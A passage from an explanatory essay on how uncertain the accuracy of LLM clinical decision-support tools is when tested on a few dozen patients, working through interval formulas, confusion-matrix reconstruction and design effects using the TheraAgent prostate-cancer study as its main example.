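# Judging LLM clinical decision support tested on a few dozen patients

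## How LLM clinical tools come to be tested on so few patients

Clinical decision support is software that uses information about a patient to help a clinician make a decision. It might return a likely diagnosis, a warning about combining two drugs, or a forecast of how the patient will respond to a treatment. Older systems mostly applied statistical formulas or rules that experts wrote by hand. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many developers have instead built systems around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of writing. An LLM can work directly from the scan reports, letters and laboratory results in a patient's hospital record. The model is seldom the whole product. Developers add instructions (prompts), reference documents, sometimes a store of earlier cases, and sometimes several copies of the model with different jobs,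 called agents. Here, "tool" means the model and these additions together, since a hospital would use them together.

To test a tool, researchers gather the records of a group of real patients, called the cohort, and give the tool each record with the answer withheld. They then compare its prediction or advice with a reference standard, the answer they have decided to treat as correct. Sometimes the standard is a later outcome, such as whether the patient was alive after a year. Often it is a human judgement. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies of LLMs in tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists decide together on a patient's treatment. In 29 of those studies, the standard was the real board's decision.

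Accuracy is the share of answers that match the standard. It treats every mistake alike, so researchers usually report some other measures next to it, and all of them come from one small table, the confusion matrix. Take an invented example of 40 patients who received a cancer drug, 25 of whom responded to it:

| | Tool predicts response | Tool predicts no response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient responded | 22 | 3 | 25 |
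| Patient did not respond | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The tool is right about 29 of 40 patients, an accuracy of 72.5%. It identifies 22 of the 25 actual responders, a sensitivity of 88%, and 7 of the 15 non-responders, a specificity of 46.7%. So it is good at spotting people the drug will help but no better than a coin flip at spotting those it won't. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, which is the share of the tool's positive predictions that are right (here 22 of 30, or 73.3%). It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors, or 44 / (44 + 8 + 3) = 80%. The seven correctly predicted non-responders are not in that formula, so F1 can be higher than accuracy.

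Accuracy can also make a tool look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a condition that appears in 5% of notes. A model that always answers "negative" would be 95% accurate but miss every case.

### How common small tests are

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 gave the models exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,048 (23%) used data from real patients. Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomized trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance and follow them forward in time.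 At least a quarter of all 4,609 studies had a sample smaller than 30, though some of the small samples will be exam questions or invented cases rather than patients.

The share of studies with real patients has probably grown. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites an earlier review by Bedi and colleagues in which only 5% of 519 studies used real patient data. But the two reviews may have used different criteria, so the comparison is rough.

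Typical sample size varies a good deal by specialty. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found 109 radiology studies up to the end of 2024 that measured an LLM's performance on cases. The median study used 134 cases, the middle half used between 100 and 230, and the full range was 5 to 32,951. 65% of the studies took their cases from public datasets and only 27% from hospitals. Public cases already come with answers, which probably explains part of why the median is well above 30.

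The figure is lower for diagnosis. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) list the number of cases in each of 83 studies that tested generative AI on diagnosis. The median calculated from that list is 60 cases, and 20 studies used fewer than 30. They rated 63 of the 83 studies at high risk of bias. The two main reasons were that test sets were small and that nobody outside the companies knows what data the models were trained on.

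*Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 studies, which ranged in size from 6 written vignettes to 4,786 patients. Only 10 used real clinical data. Two of the tests on real patients had 44 and 7 patients. In the smaller one, GPT-4o agreed with the reference on the antibiotic for all seven patients but got the isolation precautions wrong for five (71%).

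Much larger datasets exist. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a review of 21 systems that join an LLM to explicit rules or other symbolic methods, gives a median of 2,398 data points. But a data point in that review may be a clinical note, and one patient can have many notes.

### Why the cohorts stay small

McKinney and colleagues say that case availability, time and funding limit sample size in practice, and that all three limits can result from a need for human review.

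Patient availability matters most with a new or rare treatment, because researchers can check a forecast only against patients who have already had the treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lutetium-177 PSMA therapy, a radioactive drug for advanced prostate cancer, only in 2022. UroToday (2026) describes another attempt to predict response to it, in which Roseland and colleagues used scan measurements and radiation doses from 28 patients. So the shortage has little to do with LLMs as such. Outcomes also take time. If a study is predicting survival beyond twelve months, a patient who began treatment less than a year ago cannot yet count as a success.

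Privacy is a second limit. Many of the strongest models run on their makers' servers, and Konzmann and colleagues point out that sending patient records there raises questions under American and European privacy law. A hospital can avoid this by running a smaller model on its own machines. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* did this in a prospective test on 17 patients. One of its two models agreed with the tumor board on whether to aim for a cure in 16 cases, and the other in 10. But the team can't release the data, again for privacy reasons, so another hospital can't simply add its own patients and analyse all the cases together.

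Another reason is that expert review takes a lot of time. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, five breast surgeons needed about 1,025 hours over seven months to review 1,336 records by hand, or roughly 46 minutes a record. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* gives a lower estimate of 15 to 20 minutes for a different disease. At the surgeons' pace, 35 records would take about 27 hours and 1,000 records about 767 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work for one specialist. The workload grows faster when several experts mark the answers of several models. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* had only 15 vignettes, but with three systems answering and three paediatricians marking, that makes 135 readings if each paediatrician read every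 answer.

Even a study with access to a large archive may test few patients. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults in north-west England. They sampled patients to cover a wide range of complexity and risk, then excluded those whose data were too poor, leaving 277.

Convention plays some part too, I suspect a larger one than most papers would admit.

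*Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, a study of treatment decisions for 80 patients at one centre, acknowledges that its cohort is small but defends the size as comparable to those in earlier key publications.

### TheraAgent: 35 real patients and 400 synthetic ones

A study from March 2026 has most of these features, and its tables are clear enough for a reader to check. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TheraAgent*, built a tool to predict how patients will fare on lutetium-177 PSMA therapy. (This is a different Chen from the *Nature Medicine* review. The treatment-planning system that Li, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TheraAgent*, describe is also unrelated, despite the name.)

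PSMA is a protein on the surface of prostate cancer cells. Doctors first inject a tracer that binds to it and shows up on a PET scan, then a drug that binds to it and carries radiation to the tumour. The patients have metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer, which has spread and keeps growing even though treatment has cut off the male hormones that feed it. Many get little benefit from the therapy. Doctors track the disease with PSA, a protein in the blood, and 46% of patients had a PSA response in VISION, the large trial behind the therapy's approval, compared with 66% in a second trial, TheraP. Reliably forecasting who will respond could spare some patients several costly cycles of radiation.

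Before treatment, the tool makes two yes-or-no predictions for each patient: whether PSA will fall by at least half within two cycles, and whether the patient will survive more than twelve months. Checking these predictions against laboratory values and dates takes little work, but patients are scarce.

The work begins with three LLM agents, each of which handles one kind of document:

- The Radiologist agent takes the PET/CT report and extracts how strongly the tumours express PSMA, where the cancer has spread, and roughly how much of it there is.
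- The Biochemist agent extracts PSA and its trend, haemoglobin, two enzymes and kidney function from the laboratory results.
- The Oncologist agent extracts earlier treatments, other illnesses and general fitness from the clinical notes, which may be in more than one language.

Each agent also outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1. A fourth agent, the Integrator, merges the three extracts into one profile. It is instructed to give more weight to extracts with higher scores and to go back to the underlying evidence where the extracts conflict.

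The profile then serves as a query to two stores. One is a memory of past cases, which Chen and colleagues call SEA-Mem. Each entry holds a patient's profile and known outcome. The tool retrieves the *k* most similar cases and computes the share with a good outcome,

P = (1/*k*) × (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₖ),

where *y* is 1 for a patient who did well and 0 for one who did not. When three or more stored cases share a combination of features, the memory also keeps the outcome rate for that combination as a "pattern". New cases go in as their outcomes become known. The other store is a knowledge base of 23 publications on the therapy, chosen with guidance from nuclear medicine physicians, from which the team drew 11 prognostic factors. A final LLM step receives the profile, the similar cases and the retrieved trial passages, and produces the two predictions with citations to each.

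The sequence can be seen in one of the paper's patients, a 68-year-old man with high PSMA uptake and cancer that had spread only to bone. GPT-4o on its own treated the bone metastases as a sign of advanced disease and predicted a bad result on both outcomes. TheraAgent retrieved the cases of five similar patients, four of whom had responded (P = 0.8), along with trial evidence that high uptake and the absence of liver metastases are favourable. It correctly predicted a good result on both outcomes.

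The real cohort has 35 patients from one hospital, of whom 18 had a PSA response and 22 survived past twelve months. Every method runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The baselines, the simpler or older methods a new tool has to beat, include GPT-4o with a plain prompt, GPT-4o with retrieval from the same 23 publications (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), and general-purpose medical agent systems such as MDAgents and MedAgent-Pro. The patient counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

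| Method | PSA response correct | 12-month survival correct | Overall accuracy | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 of 35 (48.6%) | 17 of 35 (48.6%) | 48.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o with RAG | 23 of 35 (65.7%) | 23 of 35 (65.7%) | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| MDAgents | 21 of 35 (60.0%) | 23 of 35 (65.7%) | 62.9% | 68.6% |
| MedAgent-Pro | 19 of 35 (54.3%) | 21 of 35 (60.0%) | 57.1% | 62.8% |
| TheraAgent | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 75.7% | 82.1% |

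Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes. In a cohort this size, each patient accounts for 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on either outcome.

Because there were so few real cases, the team added 400 synthetic patients, whose records an LLM wrote from profiles based on trial statistics. Half are clear cases, 30% are ambiguous, and 20% are misleading, meaning their surface features point away from the true prognosis.

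| Method | All 400 | Clear (200) | Ambiguous (120) | Misleading (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.8% | 79.5% | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o with RAG | 76.8% | 89.5% | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| MDAgents | 73.3% | 86.0% | 66.7% | 51.3% |
| MedAgent-Pro | 71.5% | 83.0% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| TheraAgent | 87.0% | 95.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

Chen and colleagues present TheraAgent as, to their knowledge, the first agent-based tool for this kind of therapy, and say it significantly outperforms all the baselines. In the abstract, they report a lead of more than 20% over MDAgents and MedAgent-Pro. On the real patients the gaps are 12.8 and 18.6 percentage points, so the 20% makes sense as a relative gain (75.7 is about a fifth more than 62.9). They particularly emphasize the misleading cases, where TheraAgent leads the next best method by almost 24 points, and attribute that lead to grounding the predictions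 in trial evidence.

They also removed the components one at a time and reran the test on the real patients. Overall accuracy fell to 65.7% without the three expert agents, 70.0% without the memory and 72.9% without the trial evidence. They conclude that all three contribute.

The paper discusses limits only briefly. It says performance "leaves room for improvement", attributes this to the difficulty of the task and the scarcity of data, and lists datasets from several centres and prospective validation among the next steps.

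## How uncertain an accuracy from 35 patients is

Chen and colleagues give TheraAgent's accuracy to one decimal place with no interval around it, which is normal in the field. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, informally searched for psychology articles that gave performance scores for LLMs and found that fewer than half included any measure of uncertainty. A reader can usually calculate the missing interval from just the number of patients and how many of them the tool got right.

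An accuracy measured on 35 patients is uncertain because it depends on which patients were sampled. Another 35 similar patients could include a few more easy or hard cases, which would change the score. The true accuracy is the share of answers the tool would get right over all patients like those in the cohort. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method meant to capture this true value in 95% of repeated samples. The share of intervals that actually capture it is the method's coverage, which can be well below 95%.

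### From percentages back to counts

The first step is to turn each percentage back into a count, as in the results table of the previous section. TheraAgent was right about 27 patients on PSA response (0.771 × 35 = 26.99) and 26 on survival. (The overall accuracy of 75.7% combines two predictions about each patient, and reading it as 53 successes in 70 would probably make the interval too narrow.)

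This step can also reveal errors in the reported figure. With 35 patients, an accuracy of 74.3%, 77.1% or 80.0% is possible, but 76.0% isn't. A percentage that matches no whole number of patients may mean that some patients were left out of the calculation, that the figure is an average over several runs, or that someone made a typing error. The TheraAgent paper has one small mismatch. As an example of a pattern in the tool's memory, Chen and colleagues describe 8 patients with high PSMA uptake and no liver metastases, 7 of whom responded, and give the response rate as 77.8%. But 7 of 8 is 87.5%, while 77.8% is 7 of 9. This is presumably a slip, and the results don't depend on the example.

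### Four formulas for the interval

Here *x* is the number of patients the tool got right, *n* is the number tested, and *p̂* is the observed accuracy, *x*/*n*. For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

The **Wald interval** is the one in most textbooks:

*p̂* ± *z* × √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n* )

For 27 correct out of 35, the standard error is √(0.771 × 0.229 / 35) = 0.071. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.139, so the interval runs from 63.2% to 91.1%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which an average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. It also estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy, which works poorly when that accuracy is very high. If a tool gets every patient right, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is zero, so the interval has zero width.

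The **Wilson interval** avoids this by working in the other direction. It considers each possible true accuracy in turn, computes the standard error for that accuracy, and keeps the value if the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

( *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For 27 of 35, the formula gives (0.826 ± 0.150) / 1.110, or 61.0% to 87.9%. The interval is centred on 74.5% rather than the observed 77.1%. As Anglin explains, the formula in effect adds about four invented observations, half successes and half failures, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. The pull is noticeable with 35 patients but nearly vanishes with 1,000.

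The **Clopper-Pearson interval** uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a tool would have only a 2.5% chance of getting 27 or more right. Its upper end is the accuracy at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of getting 27 or fewer. Both ends are quantiles of a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 that spreadsheets and statistics packages include:

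lower = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(*x*, *n* − *x* + 1)

upper = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

For 27 of 35 these come to 59.9% and 89.6%.

The Bayesian version uses a **Beta posterior**. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. The updated distribution is Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*), here Beta(28, 9), and its middle 95% runs from 60.8% to 87.9%. This range is a credible interval, which means that, given the starting assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Many people mistakenly read ordinary confidence intervals the same way.

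The table adds a harder case, the seven-patient infection test from the previous section, in which GPT-4o agreed with the reference antibiotic every time.

| Method | 27 of 35 | 7 of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 63.2% to 91.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 61.0% to 87.9% | 64.6% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 59.9% to 89.6% | 59.0% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 60.8% to 87.9% | 63.1% to 99.7% |

The choice of formula matters little for TheraAgent, since it moves no bound by more than about three and a half percentage points. Under any of the formulas, the data are consistent with a tool that is wrong about anywhere from one patient in eight to nearly four in ten. For survival, where the tool was right about 26 of the 35 patients, the Wilson interval is 57.9% to 85.8%.

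The Agresti-Coull interval, which Anglin prefers for its simplicity, can also be worked out on a pocket calculator. It is the Wald formula applied after adding two successes and two failures to the data. Here that makes 29 successes out of 39, which gives an interval of 60.7% to 88.1%.

### Which intervals keep their promise

The main study of this question for language models is by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated tests so that they would know the true accuracy and could check how often each type of interval contained it. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 simulated tests. They then computed intervals for every test at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how many contained the true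 accuracy. They repeated the whole procedure five times with different random seeds.

The Wald interval contained the true accuracy less often than its stated level at all the small sizes. Even with 100 questions, the 95% version contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did badly. This popular method draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the scores. It can only reuse the observed results, so if a test has no errors, the new samples have none either, and the interval again has zero width. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated levels at every size. Clopper-Pearson never fell below its stated level but was wider than necessary.

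Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson interval or the Beta posterior. They accept that the CLT works well with thousands of examples, but they don't name a size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the test. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to run and no worse on large samples, so there is little reason to risk using the CLT. The Bayesian method starts with a uniform assumption, which treats every accuracy as equally likely, though few people think a serious clinical tool is as likely to be 5% accurate as 75%. To test the effect of this assumption, they drew the true accuracies from narrower ranges. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide at small sample sizes, which is safer than being too narrow because it doesn't overstate how precisely the accuracy is known.

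Two later simulations agree about Wald and bootstrap intervals. Arawjo tested 11 methods on data scored as right or wrong. With 30 items, Wald intervals contained the true value 80% of the time on synthetic data and 91% of the time on samples from real benchmark results, while Wilson intervals did so 96% of the time on both. He strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and his software reports no statistics below 15. Anglin varied the true score from 50% to 95% and the sample size from 10 to 250. With fewer than 50 cases and a high true score, Wald intervals often contained the true score less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

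The shortfall depends heavily on the true accuracy, and the binomial distribution gives it exactly for a cohort of 35. If a tool's true accuracy is 77%, Wald intervals contain it 91% of the time and Wilson intervals 93%, so both fall slightly short of 95%. If the true accuracy is 95%, the figures are 83% and 97%, so the textbook Wald formula is least reliable for studies with the best results. A tool this accurate gets all 35 patients right in about one test out of six, and each of those tests gives a Wald interval of 100% to 100%, which excludes the true accuracy.

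### How slowly the interval narrows

The next table gives Wilson intervals for an observed accuracy of 80% at different cohort sizes. At every size shown, 80% is a whole number of patients.

| Patients | Number right | 95% interval | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58.4% to 91.9% | 33.5 |
| 35 | 28 | 64.1% to 90.0% | 25.8 |
| 50 | 40 | 67.0% to 88.8% | 21.8 |
| 100 | 80 | 71.1% to 86.7% | 15.5 |
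| 250 | 200 | 74.6% to 84.5% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77.4% to 82.4% | 5.0 |

The width of the interval around an accuracy shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes about four times as many patients. Going from 20 patients to 35 narrows the interval by almost eight percentage points, while going from 250 to 1,000 narrows it by only five. A team with 35 patients would narrow its interval a lot by adding 35 from a second hospital, but the interval would still be nearly 20 points wide.

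### Recovering the confusion matrix

Accuracy combines the tool's results on patients who had the good outcome and patients who didn't. A doctor considering withholding a treatment needs to know how the tool does on each group. Chen and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity, but they report F1 and the number of patients with each outcome, which together with accuracy are often enough to reconstruct the confusion matrix.

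Write *E* for the number of errors and *TP* for the number of true positives, meaning patients with the good outcome whom the tool correctly predicted would have it. Then F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *E*), and rearranging gives

*TP* = *E* × F1 / ( 2 × (1 − F1) )

For example, GPT-4o with retrieval, one of the baselines, was correct about survival for 23 of the 35 patients, so *E* is 12. Its F1 was 70.0%, so the formula gives *TP* = 12 × 0.7 / 0.6 = 14. It was therefore correct for 14 of the 22 patients who survived past twelve months. Its other 9 correct answers were among the 13 patients who died within the year.

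A computer can do the same by brute force. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a method that tries every possible pair of true positives and true negatives and keeps those that reproduce all the printed scores after rounding. With 22 survivors and 13 non-survivors, there are only 322 pairs to try. If none fits, either a printed score is wrong or the test didn't work as the reader assumed. The method is available as free software, and *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes how it handles 20 common scores. The check only works if a paper reports enough information. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) describes an attempt to rebuild the confusion matrices behind 2,456 published results. For 823 of them, about a third, there was too little information to try.

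The TheraAgent table has 16 pairs of accuracy and F1 (eight methods on two outcomes). Twelve of these pairs fit exactly one confusion matrix. The other four, including both of TheraAgent's, fit none.

For survival, TheraAgent made 9 errors and has a reported F1 of 82.9%, so the formula gives 21.8 true positives. The nearest possible counts are 22, for which F1 would be 83.0%, and 21, for which it would be 82.4%. This implies that the tool recognized either all 22 survivors but only 4 of the 13 patients who died within the year, or 21 survivors and 5 of the patients who died. For PSA response, the reported F1 is 81.2%. The nearest possible count gives 81.0% and implies that the tool recognized 17 of 18 responders and 10 of 17 non-responders.

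But the nearest counts may not be the real ones. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) warn in their tutorial *Performance metrics in machine learning* that a failed check doesn't prove the experiment contained an error. The check assumes a single test in which the tool gave an answer for every patient, but the reported figures could be averages over several runs.

Unanswered cases would also explain the mismatch. Suppose TheraAgent gave no usable answer for two patients, and the team counted these as wrong in the accuracy but left them out of F1. For survival, that makes 26 right, 7 wrong and 2 unanswered. With 17 true positives, F1 is 34/41, or 82.9%, which matches the printed figure. For PSA response, 13 true positives give 26/32, or 81.25%, which much software rounds to 81.2%. Two is the only number of unanswered cases that works for either outcome, and it also fits the two baseline results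 that had no match. But the paper doesn't mention unanswered patients, so this explanation is a guess.

The guess matters a good deal, because it leads to a very different tool:

| Possible survival result | F1 | Survivors recognized | Non-survivors recognized | 95% interval for non-survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answered, 22 true positives | 83.0% | 22 of 22 | 4 of 13 (30.8%) | 12.7% to 57.6% |
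| All answered, 21 true positives | 82.4% | 21 of 22 | 5 of 13 (38.5%) | 17.7% to 64.5% |
| Two unanswered, 17 true positives | 82.9% | 17 of 22 | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 42.4% to 87.3% |

If the tool answered everyone and had 22 true positives, it predicted survival for 31 of the 35 patients, including 9 of the 13 who died. If two answers were missing, it did moderately well on both groups. The accuracy is 74.3% in both cases, and the F1 is almost the same. One extra line in the paper, giving the counts of true and false positives and negatives, would show which case is correct.

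### Sensitivity and specificity in small groups

The table also shows that, as Anglin states, the sample size for a score is the number of cases in its denominator. TheraAgent's specificity for survival is therefore based on only the 13 patients who died within the year. It correctly identified 4 of them, which gives an interval from about 13% to 58%. A tool that recognizes anywhere from one in eight to more than half of the patients who will die within the year could produce this result.

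Anglin gives a larger example, in which a classifier finds 88% of 30 positive cases. The Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%, so Wald is too optimistic at both ends. Those 30 cases are still more than twice the number of non-survivors TheraAgent had.

F1 is a poor substitute for these figures because it ignores true negatives, so it depends on which outcome the researchers call positive. In one example from Baygin and colleagues, swapping the labels raises F1 from 72.7% to 98.4% without changing any prediction. For TheraAgent, the positive outcome is survival. If it were death within twelve months, 4 true positives and 9 errors would give an F1 of 8/17, or 47%, while the two-blanks matrix would give 72%.

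The four formulas above don't apply to F1 either, because it isn't a simple share of patients. Anglin tested the ordinary bootstrap on F1 when 10% of cases were positive, and with 30 to 100 cases the coverage rarely reached 90%. Adding one invented case to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before resampling almost always raised the coverage to 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that also starts with one extra case per cell. For the matrix with 22 true positives and 9 errors, this method gives an F1 interval of about 68% to 90%. So the printed F1 of 82.9%, like the accuracy, is uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

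### When there were no harmful errors

Studies often report safety results as "no harmful errors occurred". Suppose two doctors reviewed all 35 of a tool's answers and judged that none would have harmed the patient. The observed rate of harm is zero, but the true rate could still be above zero.

If the tool harms a share *h* of patients, the chance that one patient escapes harm is 1 − *h*, and the chance that all *n* do is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The upper bound on *h* is the highest rate at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

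(1 − *h*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *h* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 35 patients, *h* is 8.2%. A tool that harms one patient in twelve would harm none of the 35 about one time in twenty.

A simpler version is easy to remember. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *h*) = ln(0.05), which is −2.996. When *h* is small, ln(1 − *h*) is close to −*h*, so *h* is roughly 3/*n*. This is called the "rule of three" and means that after no events in *n* patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. For 35 patients that gives 8.6%, slightly more than the exact answer.

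This is a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, because the harm rate can't be below zero. Two-sided intervals reach higher. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compares how chatbots respond to one written scenario. Some behaviours never appeared in 30 responses, which gives a Wilson interval of 0 to 11.4%. For no harm in 35 patients, the interval would be 0 to 9.9%.

A cohort of 35 is especially weak evidence about rare harms. If a tool gives dangerous advice to one patient in a hundred, the chance of seeing none in 35 patients is 0.99³⁵, or 70%. A test of this size would therefore probably find no dangerous advice, whether or not the tool is safe enough to use. The upper bound on the rate of harm is also higher when only some of the patients can be affected. A tool can falsely predict survival only for patients who will not survive, and if it had made no such error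 among 13 of them, the true rate could still be 21%.

### Calibration and subgroups

A doctor might want a probability from the tool as well as a yes or no. A probability is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that among patients given an 80% chance of responding, about 80% do respond. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration. Baygin and colleagues built three sets of predictions for the same 5,000 simulated cases. All three had an accuracy of 76.9% and ranked the cases in the same order, but only one was well calibrated. The probabilities in another were far too moderate, and those in the third were far too extreme.

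Testing calibration means sorting patients by predicted probability and comparing each group's average prediction with what happened. With 35 patients, five equal groups have seven people each. If the tool gave one group an 80% chance of responding and six of the seven responded, the result would be close to the prediction, but the Wilson interval would run from 49% to 97%. The true response rate in that group could be 50%, which would make the tool badly overconfident, and the test would be unlikely to detect it. Fitting a smooth curve through all the patients uses the data more efficiently than grouping them, but there are still only 35 outcomes to fit.

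TheraAgent's predictions can't be sorted by probability in any case, because Chen and colleagues score only yes-or-no predictions. Inside the tool, the agents' confidence scores and the share of similar past patients who did well look like probabilities. Chen and colleagues don't check whether either is calibrated, and 35 patients would be too few to do so.

By the same arithmetic, 35 patients are too few to answer most questions about subgroups. Suppose seven of the patients had liver metastases and the tool was right about five of them. The interval would be 36% to 92%, so the tool might be nearly useless for these patients or better for them than for everyone else. Comparing two subgroups is harder still, since both figures are uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about much larger tests, such as a mathematics benchmark whose roughly 300 problems are divided into 23 categories,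 some with fewer than three problems.

TheraAgent also uses small subgroups to make its predictions. A pattern in its memory can be based on only three past patients. If all three responded, the stored response rate is 100%, but the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%. The paper's example, with 7 responders among 8 patients, has an interval of 53% to 98%. The final step receives these rates as evidence, but nothing in the published description suggests that it also receives their uncertainty.

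### What no interval covers

All these formulas assume that the 35 patients are a random sample of the people on whom a hospital would use the tool. They measure only the uncertainty that comes from which patients happened to be sampled. *Not the Same Protector* states unusually clearly that its intervals describe variation within one experimental condition and don't support conclusions about the models in other scenarios, because the study used only one scenario.

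TheraAgent's patients weren't a random sample, because they all came from one unnamed hospital and had all had multiple cycles of the therapy. Anyone who died or became too ill to continue after the first cycle would be missing from the cohort, but the tool is meant to make its prediction before treatment starts, when nobody knows who those patients will be. They may be some of the most important patients to identify. We don't know whether the tool's predictions would be more or less accurate for them, so we can't tell whether leaving them out raised or lowered the measured accuracy. Every patient also had a scan report, laboratory results and clinical notes on file, which won't be true everywhere.

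Another hospital may also have a different mix of outcomes. Baygin and colleagues write accuracy as a weighted average: sensitivity times the share of patients who have the outcome, plus specificity times the share who don't. In TheraAgent's cohort, 63% of patients survived past twelve months. If the tool's true sensitivity is 100% and its true specificity is 4 in 13, or 31%, its accuracy at a hospital where only half of the patients survive that long would be (100% + 31%) / 2, or 65%. With the two-blanks matrix, accuracy there would be 73%, almost unchanged. So how much the headline accuracy would change at another hospital also depends on the four missing counts.

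Finally, the interval applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. TheraAgent ran on GPT-4o, and a hospital that installed it with a newer model would be using a different, untested tool, though perhaps a better one. Even with the same model, the tool changes by design because its memory keeps growing. Chen and colleagues expect this to improve the predictions, and it may. But after a year of use, the memory could hold many more cases than it did during the test, and the interval of 61% to 88% would describe an earlier version.

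## What counts as one patient and one correct answer

A study of 35 patients gives a wide interval, which can look narrower if the study counts several answers about each patient. The tool might predict two outcomes for each patient, answer a dozen questions about each record, or process every record ten times. The usual interval formulas assume that answers are independent, meaning that knowing whether the tool got one right doesn't help you guess whether it got the next one right. Answers about the same patient are rarely independent. If a scan report is misleading, the tool may be wrong about everything that depends on it.

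### The design effect

Suppose a study scores *m* answers about each patient, giving each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let σ² be the variance of one score and ρ the correlation between two scores for the same patient, known as the intraclass correlation. ρ is 0 if those scores are unrelated and 1 if the tool always gets a patient's answers either all right or all wrong.

The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. One patient's answers have *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ², which gives

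*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With independent answers it would be just *m*σ². The correlation therefore multiplies the variance by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The same factor applies to accuracy over the whole cohort, because different patients are independent. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would carry the same information, and it equals the number of answers divided by the design effect.

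Clinical researchers have long used this formula for surveys that sample patients in groups. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* applies it to patients who attend the same practice. That survey collected laboratory data from about 121 patients per practice but interviewed only 14 or 15, because interviews cost more. If ρ were just 0.05, the 121 patients would provide as much information as about 17 independent ones, and those interviewed as much as about 9. So even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large.

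TheraAgent makes only two predictions per patient, so its design effect is 1 + ρ. The table gives Wilson intervals for its pooled accuracy of 75.7% (53 of 70 predictions), using the effective sample size in place of 70.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 70 | 64.5% to 84.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 47 | 61.8% to 85.7% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 35 | 59.4% to 86.9% |

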